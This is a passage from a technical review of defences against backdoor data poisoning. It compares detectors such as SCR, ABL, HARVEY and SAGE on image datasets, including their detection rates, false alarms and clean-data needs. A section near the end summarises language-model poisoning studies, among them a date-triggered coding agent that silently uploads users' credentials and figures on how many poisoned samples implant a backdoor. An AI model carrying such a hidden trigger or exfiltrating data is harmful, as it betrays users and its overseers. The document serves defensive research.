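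As the example shows, scoring by size fails because natural differences that the references don't cover can be larger than the shift the trigger causes.

Without class screening, SCR still finds the poison but also flags about half of all clean samples. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, a 47% FPR means more than 23,000 false alarms, and only about one in 48 flagged images would be poisoned. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the shared direction to the inspected samples, so in a clean class it captures an accidental pattern in them. Those samples then score higher along that direction than the references because the references were not used in the fitting.

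The same bias probably affects clean samples in the attacked class, where screening can't help. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet each have 500 training images per class. If SCR flagged only the attacked class in each test, its average FPRs of 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet mean it deleted more than 40% of that class's clean images. On CIFAR-10, it would have deleted about a fifth.

The choice of network made little difference. With three other standard architectures, the average TPR stayed above 98.9% on all three datasets, and the average FPR stayed below 2%.

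### Where these methods can fail

Every method here needs the poison to leave a distinct trace in the features, but how visible that trace is depends on the analysis. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example where clean and poisoned features don't separate well. SPECTRE nevertheless removed almost all of these poisoned samples after whitening. Yang and colleagues show something similar for BAAT, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a natural-looking image attribute. Clean and poisoned samples overlap in a plot of the original features but separate much more clearly in the residuals.

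One detector's failure doesn't prove that an attack leaves no trace. But attackers can also target the features directly. Adap-Blend, for example, combines cover samples with a trigger that differs between training and test time, to make poisoned and clean samples harder to separate.

**Several target classes.** SCAn and SCR both compare each class with the median class, which only makes sense if most classes are clean. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, using a clean dataset 1% the size of the training data, SCAn began to miss attacked classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets. Activation clustering doesn't have this problem, because it analyzes each class separately. In its experiment on handwritten digits, all ten classes were targets.

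Comparison with the median also fails on datasets with only two classes, such as chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The median of two numbers lies halfway between them, so each is exactly one MAD away from it. SCR's Z therefore cannot exceed 1, well below the threshold of 10, however strong the backdoor is. SCAn's outlier test has the same flaw.

A clean class can contain two natural groups, which can make it look more like a poisoned class. Tang and colleagues noticed this in a face-recognition dataset, where people with both baby and adult photographs had higher SCAn scores than others, though still well below those of attacked classes. The "pets" test and a similar one by Chen and colleagues, who merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, suggest that this is often harmless, since training puts little pressure on a network to separate images that share a label.

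Uneven class sizes may be a bigger problem. A shift estimated from 20 images is much noisier than one estimated from 4,000, so small clean classes could have strong shifts by chance. The screening could then select those classes by mistake, or their shifts could raise the MAD so far that the attacked class no longer stands out. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet all have equal class sizes, so SCR's main results don't show how it would perform on data like the wildlife photographs used to test RPP.

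## Isolating poisoned samples through training, then removing them

Detectors that search a model's internal features use a preliminary model trained in the ordinary way. Other detectors change the training so that the model fits clean and poisoned samples very differently. They measure the fit by each sample's loss, normally −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. The loss is near zero for a sample that the model has learned well.

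### Networks learn the trigger first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using nine attacks one at a time. (This is not the Li behind the dropout detector.) For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. For six of them, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs.

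Li and colleagues found that it doesn't work to stop training after about five epochs and flag the samples with the lowest loss. Poisoned samples have a low average loss by then, but some still have a high loss, and missing a few can be enough for a strong attack. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too.

Their method, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), holds the clean samples back:

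1. Train for 20 epochs with one change to the usual rule. If a sample's loss falls below 0.5, push it back up.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. In the last 20 epochs, deliberately raise the loss on the isolated samples, so that the model unlearns the trigger.

A loss of 0.5 means the network assigns a probability of about 61% to the sample's label. Clean samples stay near that loss, while the network learns poisoned ones so fast that their loss falls below it. With a BadNets patch on 10% of CIFAR-10, every isolated image was poisoned, compared with only 26% without the change in step 1.

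These methods assume that the trigger is easier to learn than the images' natural content. The assumption holds less well for triggers mixed into the whole image, and after ABL, the attack success rate was 16% for the blended trigger, compared with 3% for BadNets.

ABL is also an incomplete detector. If 10% of the data is poisoned and ABL isolates 1%, its TPR can't exceed 10%, so it depends on the unlearning step to deal with the rest. It would still isolate 1% of the samples in a clean dataset, although this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point.

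### Making everything except the trigger hard to learn

An attacker can't interfere with what the defender does after receiving the data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that most detectors fail to use this advantage. The preliminary model used for detection doesn't have to be accurate, so the defender can train whichever model best separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

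Their version, confusion training, uses a small set of trusted clean samples with deliberately wrong labels.

1. Train a model normally on the suspect dataset, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches, one from the suspect dataset and one from the clean set. Give each clean sample a random wrong label, and draw new wrong labels at every step.
3. Weight the mislabelled batch more heavily, by minimising [loss on suspect batch + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled batch] / λ, with λ above 2.
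4. Discard the suspect samples with the highest loss and repeat the training on the rest, which now contain a larger share of poison.
5. Flag the samples whose labels the final model still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the link between normal features and their classes, such as wings and "bird", but not the link between the trigger and the target class, because no trusted sample contains the trigger. The labels have to keep changing because a network could memorise fixed ones. It would then also fit the whole suspect dataset, and step 5 would flag every sample.

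Qi and colleagues also flag samples only in classes that look suspicious, much as SCAn does. The clean set doesn't need correct labels, because the model from step 1 can supply them.

In tests on CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of eleven attacks. On traffic signs, it found at least 94% in each of nine attacks. The false positive rate was 3.5% or less. The attacks included Adap-Blend, for which activation clustering and SCAn found none of the poisoned samples.

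Yang and colleagues got less consistent results with 300 clean images. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found all the poison in four of the twelve attacks they tested, but none in two others, including Adap-Blend. The two teams used different amounts of clean data and probably different attack settings, so it's unclear from the published figures why confusion training found 96% of the poison from Adap-Blend in one test and none in the other.

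*ASSET* (2023) also trains on trusted and suspect data together, but it lowers the model's loss on the trusted clean samples while raising it on the suspect dataset. These two goals largely cancel for clean suspect samples, which resemble the trusted ones. Nothing in the trusted set resembles the trigger, so the loss on poisoned samples can rise, and the defender flags the samples with the highest loss.

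This assumes that the trusted set covers the normal variety of the data. A clean image unlike any in the trusted set could also have a high loss.

### Training a model that knows little except the backdoor

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) take the idea furthest with HARVEY, which needs no trusted samples. They deliberately train a strongly backdoored model and use it to recognise poisoned samples. They reason that a backdoor is far easier to learn than ten or two hundred natural classes, so a model of the poison should be more reliable than a model of clean data. Pu and colleagues build a similar model but choose the samples to unlearn by their response to an adversarial patch.

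A fixed loss threshold fails on an ordinary preliminary model because some clean samples end training with a loss as low as the poisoned ones, so any threshold that catches all the poisoned samples also catches some clean ones. But poisoned samples are still overrepresented among those with the lowest loss, and HARVEY builds on this by selecting samples repeatedly.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned. If the half with the lowest loss contains nearly all the poisoned images, their share doubles from 10% to about 20%. A new model trained on that half learns the trigger more strongly and the natural classes less well. If that model fits only 12,000 images, including all the poisoned ones, the 6,000 it fits best could be up to 83% poisoned.

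The full procedure has four stages.

1. Train on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and select the half with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new model on the selected samples for ten epochs, then spend one epoch raising its loss on the samples it should forget. Score the whole dataset again, mark the samples that the model fits well, and select the better-fitted half of them for the next round. Do this 20 times.
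3. Take the samples marked in the last round and check them with the model from the first round. Return the ones that this earlier model doesn't fit.
4. Train the final model on everything that is not still marked.

Each round scores the whole dataset, so a poisoned sample missed in one round can still be isolated in the next. Stage 3 is necessary because the last model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most of that class's clean images.

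Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of HARVEY's success to its loss function, reverse cross-entropy. For a sample with one label it equals C(1 − p), where C is a constant, and they set the threshold at C/2. This amounts to asking whether the model gives the label a probability above one half. (The threshold they print, 4.61, works out at 60% with the constant they give.)

The ordinary loss, −log p, ranks samples in the same order as reverse cross-entropy. In the paper's comparison, replacing reverse cross-entropy with the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but the threshold for the ordinary loss was set at 5, which marks any sample whose label has a probability above 0.7%. The comparison therefore shows that this threshold was bad, but provides little evidence about the loss function. A threshold of 0.69 would have split the samples at a probability of one half.

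They tested six attacks, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. The averages were:

| Dataset and network | Poison found | Flags that were right | ASR after retraining | Accuracy (without defence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 66.0% | 0.9% | 93.6% (93.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 99.7% | 67.4% | 1.2% | 88.9% (89.6%) |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 100% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 96.6% (97.3%) |
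| Traffic signs, WRN-16-1 | 99.3% | 73.5% | 0.2% | 96.8% (96.7%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 0.1% | 57.1% (57.0%) |

HARVEY's results are very good for a method that uses no clean data. In the same tests, ABL left an average attack success rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and failed completely against the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet. HARVEY is also reasonably fast, taking 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

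HARVEY's weak point is false alarms. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 55.7% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it discarded about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of them. If it discarded as many clean images from a dataset with 500 poisoned ones, only one in nine flagged images would be poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested clean datasets and other poisoning rates, but for those they report only the final model's accuracy and ASR. They do not report accuracy for the target class, where false alarms seem most likely.

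They also tested an attacker who fills the dataset with copies of a single aeroplane picture, which is as easy to learn as a trigger. The ASR stayed below 2.6%, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. They did not test TaCT or Adap-Blend, which deliberately mix poisoned and clean features.

### Starting from two known poisoned images

A defender who has already found some poisoned samples can search for similar ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes the defender has a small set of samples that an expert has checked one by one. For CIFAR-10, this set contains two clean images from each class and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

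They set three requirements for a cleaned dataset: the attack must fail, accuracy must stay close to what the original clean data would have given, and the defender must not throw away much data. Each is easy to meet alone, since a defender can stop most attacks by deleting nearly everything or keep all the data by deleting nothing.

SAGE doesn't train a preliminary model on the suspect data. It uses a separate network, trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. The defender compares the features of each suspect image with those of the 22 checked images and calculates

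score = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ)

Here simⱼ is the similarity to checked image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 checked images would score 2/22, or about 0.09, so an image has to be much closer to the two poisoned examples than to the twenty clean ones to be removed.

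Most of the tests use attacks without a trigger, in which the poison makes the model misclassify one particular test image. Against three such attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. In one setting, a rival method, EPIC, also reached 5% but discarded about 20,000 images to do so. SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

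The results for backdoors are much weaker. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10:

| ASR after cleaning | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 76% | 7% |

The "Wicked" attacks use familiar triggers but choose carefully which images to poison. FLARE, a detector that combines features from many layers, had the lowest attack success rates, but accuracy after its cleaning was only 46% to 55%, while SAGE kept accuracy above 92%. SAGE doesn't meet its own first requirement on three of the four attacks, because a backdoor that works 27% or 46% of the time has not failed.

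It also isn't clear where the two known poisoned images would come from. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake has to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, inspectors would have to check more than 1,400 images, so SAGE suits a defender who has discovered an attack some other way. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike. Han and colleagues call this the most basic threat to the method but have not yet tested it.

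### What removal achieves

Yang and colleagues tested whether a dataset is safe to train on after cleaning with SCR, their residual-based detector. They removed the flagged samples, trained a new network from scratch and compared it with three others. They trained one after removing the same number of samples from each class at random, another after removing exactly the poisoned samples, and the third on the original dataset before the attack.

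| | Removed | ASR | Accuracy | Accuracy on target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | At random | 93.56% | 94.58% | 92.55% |
| | By SCR | 0.54% | 94.61% | 92.95% |
| | Exactly the poison | 1.11% | 94.87% | 95.26% |
| | Nothing (unpoisoned data) | – | 94.97% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | At random | 66.52% | 74.34% | 74.78% |
| | By SCR | 0.08% | 74.75% | 86.33% |
| | Exactly the poison | 0.20% | 74.62% | 89.89% |
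| | Nothing (unpoisoned data) | – | 74.54% | 87.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | At random | 59.59% | 62.87% | 67.56% |
| | By SCR | 0.12% | 63.11% | 85.78% |
| | Exactly the poison | 1.12% | 62.98% | 88.22% |
| | Nothing (unpoisoned data) | – | 62.96% | 82.00% |

SCR brings the ASR below 1% on all three datasets, and the random control shows that this isn't just the effect of having less data. The control is strict because it deletes as many target-class images as SCR does, and so removes some of the poison by chance. That probably explains why its ASR is only about 60% on Tiny ImageNet.

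Oddly, SCR yields a lower ASR than removing exactly the poisoned samples. This is probably because SCR also deletes clean images of the target class, so the new network predicts that class less often. Consistent with this, accuracy on the target class is 2 to 4 points lower with SCR than with exact removal, while overall accuracy is nearly the same.

These small gaps are uncertain, however. On Tiny ImageNet, exact removal scores 6 points higher on the target class than the original clean dataset, although it adds no clean images. Much of that difference is probably chance, because there are only 50 test images per class.

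### How much poison can stay behind

In one ABL experiment, Li and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained from scratch, but the BadNets ASR was still 100%. All 500 deleted images were probably poisoned, while 4,500 other poisoned images remained in the training set.

Li and colleagues note that some strong attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned samples. A detector that catches 98% of 5,000 poisoned samples would still leave 100. Yet HARVEY missed about 73 of 5,000 warped images in one test, and the retrained model's attack success rate was only 1.2%. The number that can safely remain evidently depends on the trigger.

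Research on language models suggests that poisoning can work even when the poisoned samples are a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

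Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a higher threshold for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. If the system date is in 2026, the backdoored version also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it. The attacker trains and publishes the model in this experiment, but the results still show how much poisoned data the backdoor needs.

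The numbers of poisoned and clean examples were varied separately over 161 training runs, and a backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors were common with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how easy the backdoors would be to notice. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the installed backdoors also fired without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests.

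Neither 250 nor 750 is a safe limit for other models. Souly and colleagues trained from scratch and tested nothing between 100 and 250, while Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model and used a strict criterion for success. Near their threshold, four runs with the same mix of data but different random seeds had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

If k poisoned samples are enough for the attack to succeed and the attacker plants N, the detector must find more than a fraction 1 − k/N of them. With k = 250, this requires a true-positive rate (TPR) just above 50% against 500 poisoned documents, but above 99% against 25,000. An attacker can therefore defeat a detector with a fixed TPR by adding more poisoned samples, though larger numbers are usually easier to detect.

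False alarms are the harder problem at this scale. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contains roughly 155 million clean documents. A detector with a 1% FPR would flag about 1.5 million of these along with the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could probably delete all the flagged documents without losing too much data, but not check them by hand.

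## How many trusted clean samples a detector needs

Detectors use trusted clean samples to describe what normal data looks like and to set the threshold between normal and suspicious scores. RPP, the noise-based detector, uses them only to set the threshold. SCR, the residual-based detector, uses the same clean samples for both purposes. It rebuilds each suspect sample's features from the clean samples, then scores the clean samples themselves to set the threshold.

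A modest set of trusted clean samples can be enough to estimate a detection threshold, because the threshold is a single number. Describing what clean data looks like takes more samples as the number of classes grows, because the samples have to cover the normal variation within every class.

### Detectors that need none

A detector without trusted clean samples has to rely on other information or assumptions. The spectral method needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and SPECTRE needs the fraction of the class that is poisoned. HARVEY assumes that the backdoor is easier to learn than the natural classes. FLARE, as Han and colleagues describe it, splits the dataset into two clusters and assumes that the more stable one contains the poisoned samples.

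When such an assumption fails, a detector can miss nearly all the poisoned samples. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues, FLARE found at least 97% of the poisoned samples in four attacks but 7% or less in seven others. SPECTRE found 86% on average, but the researchers had given it the target class and the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

### What the measurements show

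Yang and colleagues varied SCR's references from 3 to 50 per class. The TPR rose until about 30 per class and then levelled off, while the FPR kept falling. Lin and colleagues varied RPP's clean set from 100 to 1,000 samples in total, and the TPR hardly changed. In this experiment they used only the BadNets trigger and tested no sets smaller than 100. Rajabi and colleagues used 500 clean samples for images and audio and between 100 and 500 for graphs, but did not test how this number affects MDTD, their distance-based detector.

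SCR's figure is per class and the other two are totals, so they need converting before anyone compares them.

| Detector | Clean samples | Total for 10 classes | Total for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, default | 30 per class | 300 | 3,000 |
| SCR, smallest tested | 3 per class | 30 | 300 |
| RPP, default | 100 in all | 100 | 100 |
| MDTD, for images | 500 in all | 500 | 500 |

For CIFAR-10, 300 references are 0.6% of the training set. For CIFAR-100, 3,000 references are 6%, and a person checking one image a minute would need 50 hours to check them. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so checking its references would take twice as long.

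Some detectors need even more trusted samples. Han and colleagues note that De-Pois, an older detector, assumes that 20% of the training data is verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its F1 score falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share drops to 0.5%.

A shortage of clean samples doesn't always explain a poor result, though. The original experiments with PSBD, the dropout-based detector, used about 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used 300, and PSBD's average TPR was only 74%. But it caught more than 90% of the poisoned samples in nine of the twelve attacks. The low average came from three clean-label attacks in which it found almost nothing, and a slightly misplaced threshold is unlikely to produce that pattern.

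### Why few references cause misses

SCR calculates its threshold separately for each suspicious class:

threshold = s̄ + t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/m)

Here m is the number of references in the class, and s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for σ̂ being an estimate. Yang and colleagues choose t so that 1% of clean samples (β = 0.01) should score above the threshold.

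The allowance has to be large when there are few references. The table shows how far the threshold lies above the clean mean, in estimated standard deviations. The last column shows the TPR I calculated by assuming that scores are normally distributed and that poisoned samples score 5 true standard deviations higher than clean ones on average, with the same spread.

| References in the class | Threshold | Expected TPR |
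|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 75% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 99% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 99% |

Even an unlimited number of references would lower the threshold only to 2.3, which helps explain why SCR's measured TPR levels off near 30. With three references, σ̂ is also very unreliable. In about one draw in ten, it is less than a quarter of the true standard deviation or more than 1.7 times as large, so the threshold varies widely from draw to draw.

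Three references also can't represent the natural variety of a class, so SCR rebuilds many clean samples badly. It scores each reference by rebuilding it from the other two, so the references fit even worse than the suspect samples do. This probably raises the threshold further.

Using more reference samples doesn't guarantee the intended 1% false alarm rate either, because the threshold formula doesn't account for SCR fitting its scoring direction to the suspect samples.

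### The smallest set that can flag anything

A rank-based threshold requires a minimum number of clean samples. A standard conformal test gives each suspect sample a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean samples and k is how many of them look at least as suspicious. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). With 10 clean samples that limit is 1/11, or about 0.091, so a test at α = 0.05 cannot flag any sample, however extreme. Testing at that level requires at least 19 clean samples, and testing at α = 0.01 requires at least 99.

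RPP avoids this by rounding its rank up. With 10 clean samples, α(n + 1) is 0.55, which rounds up to 1, so RPP flags anything that scores no higher than the lowest-scoring clean sample. As a result, the expected FPR is 9.1% instead of 5%, and one clean set in twenty would give a rate above 26%.

A larger set of clean samples mainly makes the false positive rate (FPR) more predictable. If the clean samples match the data, going from 100 to 1,000 samples lowers the expected FPR only from 5.9% to 5.1%, but it cuts the standard deviation from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. The average threshold barely changes, which fits the flat TPR curve that Lin and colleagues measured.

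### MDTD's rule for small sets

MDTD flags a sample if its distance from the decision boundary differs too much from the clean average. For more than 30 clean samples, Rajabi and colleagues set the permitted difference at a multiple of the standard deviation σ. If the defender accepts 15% false alarms, the multiple is 1.44. For 30 samples or fewer, they use

permitted difference = t · μ/√N

where μ is the mean clean distance and N is the number of clean samples. This looks like a mistake. A range meant to contain a new clean sample should extend t · σ · √(1 + 1/N) on either side of the mean. The published rule has the mean where the standard deviation belongs, and dividing by √N is right for the error in an average, not for the spread of individual samples.

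With 25 clean samples and 15% false alarms allowed, the two formulas give:

| Clean distances | Published rule | Range for a new sample | Clean samples flagged by published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | ±0.30 | ±0.76 | About 56% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | ±0.30 | ±0.15 | Under 1% |

So the rule can produce many false alarms or set a threshold so loose that it misses poisoned samples, depending on how much the clean distances vary. In the first case, adding a 31st clean sample to a set of 30 would switch the rule to its other formula and widen the range from ±0.27 to ±0.72. This doesn't affect the published experiments, which all used at least 100 clean samples.

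The rule for larger sets has a smaller flaw. It flags unusually short distances as well as unusually long ones, although triggered samples are supposed to lie far from the boundary, so it wastes half of the permitted false alarms. A one-sided rule could put the threshold at 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and still flag only 15% of clean samples.

### When poison gets into the clean set

In experiments, researchers can easily get clean samples because they know which images they poisoned. Rajabi and colleagues drew theirs from the training set. A real defender has to get samples from a trusted source or check them. Lin and colleagues suggest storing a small clean set when a model is first deployed and resampling it later to match the data under inspection. This assumes that someone collected clean data before the attack.

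Picking the trusted images at random from the suspect dataset is risky. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, 100 random images have only a 37% chance of containing no poison. If a clean-label attacker has poisoned 10% of one class, 30 random images from that class have only a 4% chance of containing none. Larger sets give steadier thresholds but are more likely to contain poison.

Checking the images by eye helps less than one might hope. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, found that people are good at spotting poisoned samples with changed labels, though they still miss some. When the labels are correct, people do about as well as chance. (This is the study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of such images.)

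Zeng and colleagues also measured how much defenses weaken when the supposedly clean set contains poisoned images. With 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in an image caught 99.95% of the poisoned samples. When one of the 100 was replaced with a poisoned image, it caught 3.11%. Methods for other tasks also became less effective. I-BAU, which removes a backdoor from a trained model, left an attack success rate of 12.6% with 1,000 clean images and 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

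Not every detector is this fragile. On paper, RPP's detection rate declines gradually as more poisoned samples slip into its clean set. Suppose the set has 100 samples and poisoned samples always score lower than clean ones. RPP uses the sixth-lowest score in the set as its threshold. With one poisoned sample in the set, the threshold becomes the fifth-lowest clean score, so the expected FPR falls to 5% with no loss of detection. With ten, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the ten poisoned scores, so RPP would catch about 6 in 11 poisoned samples. With twenty, it would catch 6 in 21. Lin and colleagues exclude a poisoned clean set from their threat model and didn't test one.

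A poisoned reference can do more damage when a detector uses its clean samples to describe normal data than when it uses them only to set a threshold. In the earlier two-dimensional example of SCR, the clean references were at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the trigger moved features upwards by 4. Poisoned samples at (3, 4) and (8, 4) both scored 4. If a poisoned reference at (5, 4) is added, SCR can use it to rebuild part of the trigger, and the two samples' scores along the same direction drop to about 1.0 and 1.5. The effect may be weaker with 30 references and hundreds of dimensions, but a single bad reference can hide poison as well as shift a threshold.

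SAGE, the detector that starts from known poisoned images, needs only 20 clean images for CIFAR-10. Checking 20 images thoroughly is much easier than checking 300, but each image also has more influence on the result. Han and colleagues say that a poisoned image labelled as clean would mislead the method, and they leave measuring the effect to future work.

### Coverage of classes and sources

The choice of clean samples can matter more than their number. Han and colleagues tested three attacks without a trigger, using clean images either spread evenly over the classes or drawn at random. With an even spread, SAGE found most of the poison from two known poisoned examples and wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With random draws, it needed about five known poisoned examples and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equal classes usually miss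 at least one class, which leaves SAGE with no clean example of that class for comparison.

When clean samples are used to set a detection threshold, taking the same number from each class can be the wrong choice. Matching RPP's clean set to the class proportions of the data reduces false alarms, but it can also lower the detection rate. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, matching the proportions lowered the false positive rate for BadNets from 9.2% to 3.8% and the true positive rate from 100% to 86.1%.

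SCR needs references in every class, which is difficult when some classes are rare. If the largest CIFAR-10 class keeps its 5,000 images and is 200 times the size of the smallest, the smallest has 25 images, which is fewer than the 30 references SCR uses by default.

Trusted samples from a different source than the training data cause errors that adding more of them can't fix. RPP's threshold will be too low, and it will miss poisoned images, if the trusted images resist noise better than the clean training images. If they resist noise less well, RPP will raise too many false alarms. For SCR, a difference in cameras or image processing could shift every class in the same way, making the attacked class harder to identify.

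Even 500 samples can give a poorly calibrated threshold. In their audio tests, Rajabi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 15% of their clean recordings, but it flagged 20.4% to 22.4% of 500 unseen ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap may have arisen because the model had trained on the recordings used to set the threshold, which would put them further from the boundary than unseen ones.

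### Sifting clean samples out of poisoned data

A defender with no trusted source can try to extract a clean subset from the suspect dataset. Nearly all the selected images must be clean, but this is still easier than finding all the poison, because the defender needs only a small part of the clean data and can leave out any doubtful image.

Zeng and colleagues first tried five existing ways of ranking samples, and many of the results were worse than picking at random. One method selects the images closest to each class's typical appearance, as reconstructed from a trained model. Against the clean-label attack Narcissus, none of the images it selected were clean, while 90% of randomly picked images would have been. This makes sense because Narcissus optimises its trigger to look as much like the target class as possible to a model.

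A model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned samples badly, so Meta-Sift searches for the split of the dataset for which training on one part gives the highest loss on the other. Trying every split would be impossible, so it gives each sample a weight for how likely it is to belong to one part and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It repeats this on randomly altered copies of the images and combines the results before selecting images. Across a wide range of attacks, every image it selected was clean, and existing defences worked about as well with these images as with randomly chosen clean ones, or better.

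Meta-Sift can reliably pick out some clean samples, but it is much worse at detecting poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that looked least clean, and caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average.

Meta-Sift's default selection of 1,000 images would be enough for RPP, or for SCR on ten classes, but not for the 3,000 references SCR uses on CIFAR-100. The selected images have an advantage over outside images because the preliminary model has trained on them, as it has on the rest of the dataset. However, they aren't a random sample of the clean data. If Meta-Sift favours typical images, which tend to be easy for a model, RPP's threshold would be too low and some poisoned samples would go undetected.

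## How detection varies with the type of trigger

A detector that finds every poisoned sample in one attack can miss all of them in another, because triggers leave different traces. Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on twelve attacks and averaged each result over ten runs. Two of the detectors are new here. AGPD examines the gradients samples produce inside the network, and SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a model trained to strengthen the backdoor's activations.

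The table gives the TPR, in per cent, for some of their tests. A dash means that SCAn failed to identify the attacked class.

| Attack and poisoning rate | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | FLARE | AGPD | Confusion training | SPECTRE | SAM-Beatrix | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | | |
| BadNets, 1% | 100 | – | 62 | 7 | 71 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Blended, 1% | 92 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
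| BPP, 1% | 97 | – | 98 | 2 | 97 | 0 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| SSBA, 5% | 100 | 96 | 88 | 1 | 98 | 98 | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| WaNet, 5% | 99 | 90 | 58 | 1 | 99 | 97 | 54 | 64 | 100 |
| TaCT, 2% | 98 | – | 47 | 88 | 95 | 83 | 92 | 91 | 100 |
| Adap-Blend, 1% | 90 | – | 41 | 1 | 97 | 0 | 83 | 64 | 99 |
| BAAT, 1% | 0 | – | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 100 |
| LC, 1% | 96 | – | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
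| SIG, 1% | 3 | – | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | | | | |
| Blended, 1% | 26 | 100 | 77 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 85 | 100 |
| BPP, 1% | 98 | 99 | 3 | 94 | 95 | 0 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | | | | | |
| WaNet, 1% | 4 | 98 | 6 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 68 | 51 | 100 |
| BAAT, 0.25% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 100 |

BPP reduces the number of colour shades in an image. SSBA is another name for the hidden-text trigger ISSBA. WaNet, TaCT and Adap-Blend include cover samples. BAAT, LC and SIG are clean-label attacks.

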